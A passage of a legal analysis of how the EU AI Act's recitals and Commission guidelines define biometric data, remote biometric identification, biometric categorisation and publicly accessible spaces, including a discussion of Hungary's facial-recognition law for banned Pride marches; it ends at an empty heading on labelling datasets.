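# How the EU AI Act's recitals define biometric data, remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition

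## What the recitals do, and what counts as biometric data

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and governs the sale and use of AI systems in the Union. Some of its strictest rules concern biometrics, the technology that reads people's faces, voices, fingerprints or movements. A few defined terms, such as "biometric data" and "emotion recognition system", determine whether a biometric system is illegal, tightly regulated or almost free of rules. Article 3 defines these terms, and Recitals 14 to 19, six numbered paragraphs in the preamble, explain them. A recital may repeat the article's definition, add to it or narrow it.

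### The legal weight of recitals and guidelines

An EU regulation opens with a preamble, whose recitals give the lawmakers' reasons. The articles that follow create the rights and duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, has ruled several times on the legal effect of recitals. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (215/88), decided in 1989, it held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97), decided in 1998, it held that a preamble has no binding force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04), decided in 2005, it added that a recital cannot support a reading clearly contrary to the article's wording.

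A recital can therefore decide which reading prevails when an article is open to more than one. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, notes that authorities as well as courts read articles in the light of their recitals. The case law gives less guidance on whether a recital can add a limit that the article doesn't mention. Lawyers will disagree about whether that interprets the article or rewrites it. Recital 14, on biometric data, raises this problem.

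Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, carry even less weight. Two sets matter for biometrics. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (dated 4 February 2025) cover the bans in Article 5. For high-risk systems there is so far only a draft, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (published 19 May 2026). Neither set is binding, and in both the Commission acknowledges that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

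*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No adopted version had appeared by early December. Secure Privacy still expects national regulators to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that classifies its system differently will need well-argued documentation.

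### How the Act sorts systems

The Act sets out four levels of risk. Article 5 bans practices that lawmakers considered an unacceptable threat to fundamental rights. High-risk systems are allowed, but the companies that make them and the organisations that use them must meet requirements such as data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. Some systems carry only a duty to inform people, under Article 50. The Act sets no requirements for other systems, but encourages voluntary codes of conduct. The levels can overlap, since an emotion recognition system that is not banned is high-risk and also carries a duty to inform.

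Under Article 6, a system is high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party safety checks, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 1 of that annex covers biometrics. Whether a system falls under it depends on the intended purpose that the provider (the company that develops the system) describes in its manuals, contracts and marketing. The European Commission stresses in its draft that adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The bans come first in the analysis, because if a system meets all the conditions of a ban, there is no need to ask whether it is high-risk. Being on the list does not make a system lawful, since point 1 applies only in so far as other EU or national law permits the use.

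The six recitals match the rest of the Act as follows.

| Recital | Term | Definition | Article 5 ban | Annex III, point 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Biometric data | Article 3(34) | Element of 5(1)(f), (g) and (h) | Element of (a), (b) and (c) |
| 15 | Biometric identification, as distinct from verification | Article 3(35) and (36) | 5(1)(h) | (a), which excludes verification |
| 16 | Biometric categorisation | Article 3(40) | 5(1)(g) | (b) |
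| 17 | Remote biometric identification | Article 3(41) | 5(1)(h) | (a) |
| 18 | Emotion recognition | Article 3(39) | 5(1)(f) | (c) |
| 19 | Publicly accessible space | Article 3(44) | 5(1)(h) | None: (a) also covers private places |

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk label through Article 6(3). The provider has to show that the system does one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade;
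- improving the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result;
- preparing material for an assessment that somebody else will make.

One of these is enough, because a system that only does such a job typically does not influence the substance of a decision. The provider assesses this itself, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can later disagree, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

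The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or movements. The exclusion makes sense because a profile is already a judgement about someone and usually affects the later decision. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. The tool could qualify for the exemption, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

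This leaves little room to exempt biometric systems. Biometric data is personal data by definition and AI processing is always automated, so whether a system profiles people depends only on whether it evaluates them. It is hard to argue that a system that infers anger from a voice, or illness from a walk, does not evaluate the person. According to the Commission, however, grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody predicts or concludes anything from it.

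### Which rules apply now

The biometric bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard.

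Systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 50 has kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, and Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported separate Commission guidelines on it that July. For another year, then, a biometric system that is classed as high-risk rather than banned faces no high-risk duties.

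The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves every biometric definition unchanged. It changes Article 3 only by redefining "safety component" and adding two categories of smaller company, and it does not amend Annex III. It also adds two bans to Article 5, neither of which relies on a biometric term. They have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

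### Two readings of "biometric data"

The definition in Article 3(34) has three elements. The information must be personal data, meaning it relates to an identified or identifiable person. It must result from specific technical processing, such as software converting a photograph into a numerical template. It must also concern the person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples. The Commission adds many more in both sets of guidelines, including vein patterns, DNA, body odour, gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeat and electrical signals from the brain.

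The GDPR's definition, in its Article 4(14), contains the same three elements plus a condition that Article 3(34) lacks: the data must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. Recital 14, given in full on the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, has two sentences that support different readings. The first calls for interpreting biometric data "in light of" the GDPR's definition and two parallel definitions in the data protection laws for EU institutions and for the police. The second lists what biometric data can make possible: authentication, identification and categorisation of people, and recognition of their emotions.

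The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 copied the GDPR definition, including the condition, and its recital described the two notions as "in line with" each other. The Council, which represents the national governments, removed the condition in its negotiating position of December 2022. In June 2023, Parliament kept the GDPR definition and proposed a separate, wider term, "biometrics-based data", for systems that categorise people or read their emotions. The final Act follows the Council in using a single term without the condition, and its recital provides only that the term should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR.

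On the narrow reading, recital 14 restores the GDPR's identification condition. The best argument for this is that the recital's cross-reference to the GDPR would otherwise add almost nothing, because the wording of Article 3(34) already matches the GDPR definition apart from that condition. Consistency also supports the narrow reading, since the same company will often have to apply both laws to the same camera, and giving one term two meanings makes mistakes more likely. The recital's list of uses does not by itself rule out this reading. A facial template detailed enough to identify someone can also be used to guess their age or mood, so data that meets the GDPR condition can still support all four uses.

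The broad reading takes the article as it stands. Lawmakers removed one part of the GDPR formula, which is difficult to explain as an oversight when Parliament was proposing another way to cover the same systems. Under *Nilsson* and *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, it is also risky to use a recital to restore what the legislature took out of the article. The removed condition fits badly with the rest of the Act, because the bans and high-risk entries on categorisation and emotion recognition all depend on the term "biometric data", though neither activity requires knowing who the person is.

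The European Commission takes the broad reading, chiefly for this last reason. In its 2026 draft, it explains that the definition omits the condition because the Act is meant to cover systems that use biometric data for purposes other than identifying people or confirming their identity, and it cites recital 14 in support. The Commission had already taken this position in a 2025 footnote, where it added that the GDPR's own definition continues to apply under data protection law.

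The dispute affects fewer systems than one might expect, because the GDPR condition depends on what the data makes possible, regardless of the operator's purpose, and most facial templates would meet it. The two readings differ in their results for coarser signals. For example, a call centre might measure the pitch and loudness of a customer's voice to detect irritation, and link the result to the customer's account. The link makes the measurements personal data, but pitch and loudness alone would not single out one speaker among thousands. On the narrow reading, this system uses no biometric data and so is not an emotion recognition system, while on the broad reading it is one, and is high-risk. The narrow reading would also let a provider avoid the emotion recognition rules by discarding just enough detail to make identification impossible, even though the system still judged people's moods.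 That seems a poor result for a law concerned with discrimination and intrusion. The broad reading is more convincing, but it remains the Commission's opinion until the Court rules.

### Four borderline cases

Software that infers a person's mood from the rhythm of their typing uses biometric data, because that rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but software that infers it from the words they typed does not. The workplace ban on emotion recognition therefore covers an employer that analyses keystroke timing to infer staff moods, but not one that runs sentiment analysis on their emails. The choice of reading can matter here, since a few seconds of typing might reveal agitation without being distinctive enough to identify the typist. The European Commission's 2026 draft also treats stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, as non-biometric. This is debatable, because writing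 style is arguably behaviour too and stylometry can identify an anonymous author. The Commission appears to limit biometric data to the body and its movements, which includes how a person types but excludes the text they produce.

A system that follows a suspect through camera footage by his red scarf uses no biometric data on either reading, because a scarf is not a characteristic of the person. The same goes for searches by number plate, bag or weapon. If the police add the suspect's hair and eye colour to the search, they may be carrying out biometric categorisation. The draft is less consistent on body shape. In one example, the Commission counts height and frame among the biometric identifiers that, combined with face and gait, can single out a suspect. In another, it treats tracking by clothing colour and "body outline" as non-biometric, provided the system neither extracts nor matches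 biometric features. That classification depends on the proviso, but the draft does not explain when an outline becomes a biometric feature.

Thermal cameras that count train passengers or spot trespassers on the tracks also fall outside point 1 of Annex III because, according to the Commission, they detect only that somebody is present and do not rely on biometric data. Although body heat is physiological, a count of warm shapes need not contain information about any identifiable person. Such a system can still be high-risk under a different entry, depending on where it is used. For example, thermal imaging that detects people crossing a border at an unauthorised place comes under point 7(d), on migration and border control.

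In the European Commission's view, DNA from a corpse, facial images of human remains and police records of people known to have died are not biometric data, because the definition concerns natural persons and does not extend to the dead. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, where the Commission's examples of police identification searches with high-risk systems include samples collected "from human remains". One possible explanation, which the Commission does not give, is that comparing a dead person's sample with a database of living people processes the biometric data of everyone in the database.

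## Identifying people at a distance, and where the police ban applies

Article 3(35) defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish who somebody is by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals in a database. Police software does this when it searches thousands of custody photographs for a face taken from a video. Verification, which Article 3(36) defines as a one-to-one comparison, only checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner enrolled.

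Recital 15 of the AI Act repeats most of the definition of identification and adds that consent makes no difference, so a company that searches a database for a customer's face is identifying the customer even if the customer agreed to it. The recital also goes further than the articles by excluding systems that confirm a person's identity solely to give them access to a service, a device or premises. Recital 17 repeats this access-control wording, but it does not appear in Article 3(36) or in Annex III, which exempts only verification.

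### What makes identification remote

Article 3(41) defines a remote biometric identification (RBI) system as one intended to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Point 1(a) of Annex III lists all such systems as high-risk, whoever uses them. The European Commission's 2026 draft gives as examples software that searches broadcasters' archives for public figures and a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property.

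Remote identification does not require distance, despite its name. According to the draft, a fingerprint from a crime scene meets the second element because its owner takes no part in the search. So does a sample from someone who is present but unconscious.

The 2026 draft accepts a reference database that holds a single photograph of a suspect, as well as an index of pictures from the internet. This matters for software that follows somebody from camera to camera. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasoned that following a suspect, for example to see which way he runs, can be identification, because one exception to the police ban mentions locating suspects. The draft adds that tracking counts as identification only if the system compares the person's biometric data with data in a reference database. This is closer to Article 3(35), which requires stored data, but police can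 easily meet the condition by loading one image of the suspect's face into the system.

### When a person takes an active part

Most of the difficult cases depend on whether people are actively involved. The European Commission considers them actively involved only if they consciously present themselves to a sensor installed for that purpose. Telling them about a camera is not enough. The 2026 draft applies this test to the following systems.

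| System | What the person does | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras on a metro ceiling | Walks past | RBI |
| Power-plant door that compares one face with those of everyone allowed in | Presents their face at the entrance | Not RBI |
| Stadium entrance camera that checks a blacklist | Steps in front of the camera to get in | Not RBI |
| Police check against a terrorism watchlist at a fenced area in a city square | Stands in a marked zone and faces the sensor, after public notice | Not RBI |
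| Passport gate that compares a face with the passport chip | Faces the camera | Not RBI |
| The same gate, when it also searches a criminal database | Faces the camera | RBI |

The power-plant door compares one face with many, so it does not perform verification as Article 3(36) defines it. The Commission relies on the access-control wording in the recitals to exclude the door. That wording is a weak basis on its own, because "one-to-one" in Article 3(36) is unambiguous and a recital cannot change it. However, Article 3(41) is enough to exclude the door, because it defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and an employee who presents their face is actively involved.

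The recital matters more when people do not stop and present themselves. The draft describes a "smart corridor" that films visitors from several angles as they walk into a concert and compares them with a database of registered people. Staff or automatic doors turn away everyone else. The Commission considers that registered visitors participate actively, but it does not discuss unregistered visitors, whose faces the system must also capture and compare. Because they never agreed to take part, only the access-control wording could keep the corridor off the high-risk list in their case.

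The passport gate is the hardest example to fit with the others. The traveller faces the camera as knowingly as the visitor to the fenced square, yet only the traveller undergoes RBI. This may be because the exclusion covers systems whose *sole* purpose is verification, and the criminal database adds a second purpose. But a system outside the exclusion is not necessarily remote, since Article 3(41) still requires identification without the person's active involvement.

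A better explanation is that the traveller takes part in the passport check but not in the database search, which they may know nothing about. That would be a sensible rule, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not follow it. They describe a nuclear plant where the system refuses someone entry and then searches for them on a terrorist watchlist, and they treat the search as not remote because the person took part in the check at the door. If the passport gate example is right, the nuclear plant example is probably wrong. Whether identification in the fenced square is remote would then depend on what visitors learn from the notices. The draft mentions notice of "biometric checks", but visitors could read that without learning that police are searching a watchlist.

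The inconsistency matters most at the square. The police ban does not cover border control, so the only question at the passport gate is whether the system is high-risk or outside point 1(a). At the square, police are checking faces live in the middle of a city, and if the visitors are not actively involved, the ban applies unless an exception covers the search. On the Commission's reading, the ban does not apply to the same search if there is a marked zone and a notice, even though anyone who wants to attend the event has to submit to it.

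The draft is also unclear about whether people under pressure count as actively involved. It treats a suspect's custody photograph as active involvement, although a suspect can rarely refuse one. Elsewhere, it includes samples taken in custody "with coercion" among its examples of searches under the rules for remote biometric identification. Perhaps the Commission distinguishes a suspect who submits to a routine procedure from one whom officers physically force, but it does not state this distinction.

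### From high-risk to banned

Article 5(1)(h) bans the real-time use of remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It does not ban selling such systems. The three exceptions are searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life or safety; and searching for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police can rely on an exception only where national law allows it and, as a rule, only with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

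Law enforcement covers activities by police and prosecutors, or by others on their behalf, to deal with criminal offences or threats to public security. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a shopping mall that looks for shoplifters for its own purposes is therefore outside the ban, but would break it by doing so on behalf of the police. The mall's own system would still be high-risk, and data protection law may forbid it. The guidelines cite a Dutch supermarket that could not lawfully use live facial recognition against shoplifting.

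### Live and later identification

Under Article 3(42), identification is "real-time" when the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. The definition includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by delaying identification slightly. Recital 17 adds that "near-live" material counts. Article 3(43) classes every other remote biometric identification system as "post", meaning identification comes later.

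The European Commission uses a concert to illustrate the difference between real-time and later identification. If a system screens visitors as they arrive, it identifies them in real time. If cameras only film the visitors, and the police run the recording through the system after the concert because of an incident, the identification is later. The Commission generally considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Whether identification counts as real-time therefore depends on the place as much as on the technology. Ten minutes might be a significant delay on a metro platform, but not at a concert where the audience stays for three hours.

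Later identification by police is high-risk, and from December 2027 Article 26(10) will require police to get authorisation when they use it in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use.

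Initial identification of a potential suspect needs no such authorisation, provided it rests on objective facts linked to the offence. The European Commission distinguishes it from a targeted search by what the police want to find out. Using footage of a stabbing to find out who the attacker is counts as initial identification, while finding out where an existing suspect went is a targeted search. Searches for victims and missing people are also exempt.

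Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted searches, even with authorisation. The draft's examples include scanning everyone in footage of a demonstration when police have no particular suspect. Police also may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

Some analysis of recordings is not RBI. Investigators often use software to sort footage from a crime scene and group each person's appearances so they can reconstruct what happened. The software may compare faces, but the draft keeps it off the high-risk list because nobody matches them against an outside database and all the material relates directly to the scene. The Commission relies partly on the dataset being "closed", which is an odd reason because recital 95 calls for police to use closed sets of footage when they do carry out later RBI. A more persuasive reason is that investigators are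 not trying to identify anyone. If they pick out a suspect and search the footage for his face to learn where he went, the draft treats this as a targeted search that needs authorisation.

### Which spaces are publicly accessible

Article 3(44) defines a publicly accessible space as any physical place, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people can enter, regardless of conditions for access or limits on capacity. In November 2024, Hojsík, Ódor and other members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how to distinguish these places from others (*Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). The Commission answered in its guidelines three months later, largely with examples based on recital 19.

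A concert hall is publicly accessible even though visitors need a ticket, and so is a trade fair for people over 50. A place with an unlocked gate is not public if the circumstances suggest otherwise, as with a fenced group of houses. A park inside a gated residence can be public during its opening hours and private at night. Offices are normally outside the definition if staff enter with a badge, but may be inside it if there are no entry controls. Online spaces are excluded because they are not physical, so the ban does not stop police from searching a chat room for a suspect's face in real time.

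For most of these places the recital only explains the article, but it appears to narrow the article for prisons and border control. Few people would call a prison open to the public, but thousands of unknown travellers pass through an airport's passport hall each day. A passport requirement looks much like a condition for access, and such conditions are to be disregarded under the article. The Commission nevertheless follows recital 19 and treats an airport's common areas as publicly accessible but not its border control area. The recital can be defended as an interpretation of "accessible", since the law decides who may cross a border. Still, the exclusion of border control rests much more on the recital than on the article, and a court that reads the ban strictly might not accept it.

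None of this affects the high-risk listing, because point 1(a) does not mention publicly accessible spaces. Live facial recognition by police in a private home or at a border post falls outside the ban but is still high-risk if it meets the three elements of remote biometric identification.

### The dispute over Hungary

Hungary is a real test case for these definitions. On 18 March 2025, its parliament amended three laws within 24 hours. According to the *Legal analysis* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, the amendments ban assemblies that breach the child protection law's prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality", and make attendance an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. They also let police use facial recognition in all infraction proceedings, whereas previously police could use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence.

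In these proceedings, police connect directly to a system at the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences and submit a still image. The system converts the face into a template and compares it with templates made from official photographs, including identity card, passport and driving licence photographs. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and officers decide which may be the suspect. If the image comes from police video of a march, the system identifies people in a public street, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a reference database. The dispute is therefore about real-time use and law enforcement.

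A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the Act would depend on whether police used the software in real time or after the event. EDRi argues that the system is real-time because officers can film a march, open proceedings on the spot and submit an image at once. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law goes further in *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025), arguing that a system is real-time if it identifies people fast enough to affect their behaviour during the event. That test is not in the Act and would be hard to apply, because the prospect of a fine a month later may also keep people at home.

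The Hungarian system can operate in real time even though it analyses one image at a time. The best counterargument is that recital 17 describes later identification as using pictures or footage "generated before the use of the system", and a still image always exists before anyone searches with it. Read literally, however, this would exempt a photograph that an officer submits ten seconds after taking it, which contradicts the article's inclusion of short delays. The Commission's guidelines also accept that a covert phone picture submitted for immediate search may fall under the ban. On the Commission's test, a search while the marcher is still in the crowd would normally be real-time, and a search the next day would not.

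EDRi's case against the law is stronger than its case against the police. The amended law doesn't require officers to wait until a march is over before identifying people, and the Act lets national law permit live identification only under three exceptions, none of which covers attending a banned march. But EDRi describes several of its points about police practice as assumptions, which it tried to confirm through a freedom of information request. In a later submission to a United Nations expert, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other Hungarian groups wrote that authorities "may" identify participants in near-real time, which describes what the law makes possible and isn't evidence that police have done it.

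The law enforcement condition is also open to argument, because the Act refers to criminal offences and Hungary treats infractions separately. EDRi points out that Hungarian data protection law counts infraction proceedings as law enforcement, but this supports its case less than it suggests, because the provision lists infractions alongside criminal offences and so appears to distinguish them. EDRi's argument from EU case law is stronger. To decide whether an offence is criminal, the Court of Justice considers the nature of the offence and the penalty as well as the national label, and a fine meant to punish can qualify. Organising a banned assembly is in any case a crime in Hungary, with a sentence of up to one year. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, faced charges in January 2026 over the 2025 Pride march. A live search for organisers would therefore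 meet the condition even if a search for ordinary marchers did not.

If police search footage only after a march, Article 26(10) may give participants little protection. Identifying an unknown marcher would normally count as initial identification, which needs no authorisation. The main safeguard would be the prohibition on untargeted searches, but at a banned march the police could argue that everyone in the footage is a suspect. That argument works only if attending is a criminal offence, and in that case the Act would ban a live search.

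Between 100,000 and 200,000 people joined Budapest Pride on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, according to Brussels Signal (2026). That September, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) called for infringement proceedings against Hungary ahead of another Pride event in Pécs. On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind the assembly ban violated EU law (eucrim, *Hungary*, 2026). The case did not concern facial recognition under the AI Act.

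Los Angeles Blade (2026) reported that Péter Magyar's government, which took office in 2026, let that year's Pride march go ahead on 27 June without restrictions. Shortly before the march, his interior minister said that changing the assembly laws was not an immediate priority. Allowing the march does not in itself remove the wider facial recognition power, which covers infractions as minor as jaywalking.

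## Sorting people into categories by their bodies or behaviour

Police who have no picture of a suspect can still search footage for people who fit a description. In an example from the European Commission's 2026 draft, witnesses saw a thin, light-skinned woman in her mid-thirties leave a crime scene. She was 160 to 165 centimetres tall, with dark hair and brown eyes, and software flags everyone in the recordings who matches that description. The Commission regards this as biometric categorisation. Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to specific categories on the basis of their biometric data. The software doesn't identify anyone, because it compares the people on film with a description rather than with an individual's stored biometric data.

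Under this distinction, police who used a photograph of a known suspect's face to trace her route would be using a high-risk RBI system, and from December 2027 they would need authorisation. A search by description does not need authorisation, and it is not high-risk under point 1 of Annex III unless it sorts people by a sensitive trait. Police could come close to the same result with a detailed enough description. The draft sets the limit at biometric templates that allow identification.

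Recital 16 (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 16*) repeats the definition and adds examples of categories, such as hair colour, tattoos, personality traits and political orientation. In the Commission's view, categorising people by their clothes or accessories does not count. Software therefore categorises people biometrically if it infers their religion from a tattoo of a cross, but not if it relies on a cross on a necklace.

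### Features that depend on another service

Article 3(40) excludes from its definition of a biometric categorisation system any system that is both "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The ban, high-risk listing and duty to inform for biometric categorisation therefore do not apply to such a system.

The standard example is an online shop's virtual try-on filter, which measures a customer's face to show her how a pair of glasses would look on her. According to recital 16, such a filter can be ancillary because it is of no use without the principal service, which is selling the product. The same goes for filters that let people alter their pictures on a social network.

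The recital and the article don't quite match on this exception. The article requires the categorisation to be strictly necessary, which suggests that the service could not work without it. The recital instead requires that the feature be unusable without the service. A shop can sell glasses without a filter that shows them on the customer's face, so on a strict reading of the article, the recital's own example would fall outside the exception. The two texts are consistent if "strictly necessary" refers to how the filter works, since it cannot place frames on a face without measuring the face. Otherwise the recital widens the exception, which a recital cannot do.

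The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the contrasting example of a system that analyses users' uploaded photos on a social media platform, guesses their political orientation and sends them targeted political messages. The guessing may be ancillary to the advertising, but the Commission sees no strict technical need for it. A platform can deliver an advert without analysing anyone's face. The system also fails the recital's test because a list of users' supposed politics has many uses besides that advertising. It therefore counts as biometric categorisation, and it is banned because it infers political opinions.

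Recital 16 adds a warning, absent from Article 3(40), that building a categorisation feature into another service must not be a way around the Act. For example, a shop could not hide an ethnicity classifier in its try-on filter and keep the results for marketing. The article alone would probably lead to the same answer, because the filter can show a customer a pair of glasses without determining her ethnic origin.

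The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, lists ancillary features as high-risk in its guidelines for equality bodies, but gives no reason. One possible reason is that Article 3(40) excludes them from the definition of a "biometric categorisation system", whereas point 1(b) of Annex III refers to "biometric categorisation", so the exclusion might not apply to the Annex. Recital 16 is a good argument against this reading, because it explains "biometric categorisation" itself and excludes ancillary features from it.

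### Three lists of traits

The categories in recital 16 show what counts as categorisation, but the legal consequences depend on two other provisions. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise people individually to infer their race, their religious or philosophical beliefs, their political opinions, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life. Point 1(b) of Annex III covers categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" but does not list them.

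To work out which traits point 1(b) covers, the European Commission starts from recital 54 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 54* page), which ties the high-risk category to attributes protected under Article 9(1) of the GDPR. Article 9(1) covers the traits in the Article 5(1)(g) ban, plus ethnic origin, genetic data, health data and biometric data used to identify someone. The Commission removes the traits in the ban and concludes that ethnic origin, genetic data and health are the ones that matter for point 1(b). Biometric data used for identification also remains, but it is not a trait by which anyone would sort people.

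| Trait | Example in recital 16 | Banned by Article 5(1)(g) | High-risk under point 1(b), on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, political opinions, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Only if an exemption from the ban applies |
| Race, trade union membership | No | Yes | Only if an exemption from the ban applies |
| Ethnic origin, genetic data, health | No | No | Yes |
| Membership of a national minority, language | Yes | No | Only if they reveal ethnic origin |
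| Age, sex | Yes | No | No |
| Hair colour, eye colour, tattoos | Yes | No | No, unless used to infer a sensitive trait |

The system must also infer the trait from biometric data. The draft's example is a tool that films patients walking, infers from their gait whether they have a disease that affects movement, and sorts them into early and advanced stages.

The word "individually" in the ban excludes systems that categorise a whole group without looking at its members. It still covers demographic counting, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines list as an example of individual categorisation. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a blog post by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, appears to place such counting outside the ban. The Commission's reading makes sense because a camera system must assess each visitor before it can count how many belong to each group.

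Consent does not lift the ban. The GDPR allows companies to process sensitive data with a person's explicit consent. Because the AI Act is not meant to affect the GDPR, the Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict between the two laws. The conflict seems smaller than the Forum suggests, because the GDPR permits such processing but does not require it. A dating app can therefore comply with both laws by not guessing its users' sexual orientation from their photos, even if they consent.

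### Age, sex and the word "protected"

The subtraction leaves out two traits that EU equality law plainly protects. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex and age, as well as colour, language and disability. Yet the 2026 draft keeps several systems that infer age or gender off the high-risk list:

- face or keystroke analysis that keeps minors away from betting sites, personal loans or tobacco vending machines;
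- software that guesses a customer's gender from their typing in order to personalise adverts;
- border cameras that estimate travellers' age and gender, unless the purpose is to assess the risk that they pose, which may bring the system under point 7(b).

There is a serious argument that the Commission has used a recital to narrow the Annex, although the law firm Hogan Lovells found "few surprises" in this part of the draft. Point 1(b) refers to "sensitive *or* protected" attributes. "Sensitive" is the usual word for data under Article 9(1) of the GDPR, and "protected" is the usual word in equality law. If both refer to Article 9(1), "protected" adds nothing. The Commission mentioned characteristics "protected under Union non-discrimination law" in its 2025 guidelines when it described what biometric categories can involve, and in the draft it gives the risk of discrimination as one reason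 for listing these systems.

On the other side, the Annex does not specify which law has to protect the attribute. A recital can properly settle such open wording, and recital 54 cites Article 9(1) of the GDPR. The recital also mentions age and sex, but only where it discusses biased errors in remote identification. Better Regulation's *The time to AI Act is now*, a guide to categorisation systems, connects that passage with categorisation, which the sentence doesn't support. Lawmakers evidently had age and sex in mind when they wrote the recital, yet referred only to the GDPR for categorisation. The equality law reading would also be hard to limit, because the Charter's list is open-ended and includes property and birth.

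Courts are more likely to uphold the Commission's reading because it doesn't restore anything that lawmakers deleted, unlike the attempt to bring the GDPR's identification condition back through recital 14. But it leaves the words "or protected" without a function, and a court that put equality first could object to that. If the court rejected the reading, a provider of facial age checks would face the full set of high-risk duties. The practical gap is smaller than it looks, because other entries in Annex III cover some of the worst uses. For instance, a system that decides who sees a job advert is high-risk under point 4(a) even if it infers only gender.

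### Race or ethnic origin

The GDPR treats "racial or ethnic origin" as a single item. The AI Act separates the two, so that inferring race is illegal and inferring ethnic origin is classed as high-risk. Neither the article containing the ban nor recital 30, which explains it, defines the difference, and the Commission's examples do not draw it consistently.

According to the 2025 guidelines, the ban covers a system that claims to deduce someone's race from their voice. It does not cover one that sorts people by skin colour, presumably because skin colour is visible and the system infers nothing further. It also does not cover analysing the DNA of crime victims to establish their origin. The 2026 draft describes an airport system that uses cameras to capture travellers' faces and gait, infers their ethnic origin and uses the resulting categories for passenger profiles or "targeted operational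 measures". The Commission classes that system as high-risk.

These results seem backwards. A voice carries accent and language, which have more to do with ethnicity than with race. A camera that infers origin from faces relies on physical appearance, which is what most people mean by race. If an airport can turn a banned system into a high-risk one by relabelling its categories, the ban protects very little. A court would do better to look at what the system detects, in which case the airport system might well be banned. Even if the Act allows it, data protection law may still forbid it.

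Skin colour raises a similar difficulty. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that developers may design systems that don't explicitly infer a sensitive trait but still allow much the same outcome. Suppose a nightclub's door camera sorts visitors into light and dark skin, and staff turn away those with dark skin. The software records only a colour, but the club uses it as a stand-in for race. Article 5(1)(g) covers the use of a system as well as its sale, so there is a reasonable case that the club breaks the ban even if the developer does not.

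Asylum authorities may use software that compares an applicant's voice with a pool of recorded samples to work out which country or region they come from. The draft excludes this from remote identification because the aim is not to find out who the applicant is, but it refers readers to point 1(b) without deciding whether that point applies. Region and ethnicity are different, but a dialect that only one ethnic group speaks would reveal both. Whether point 1(b) applies matters much less here, because point 7(c) separately lists tools that help officials examine asylum applications.

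### Labelling datasets

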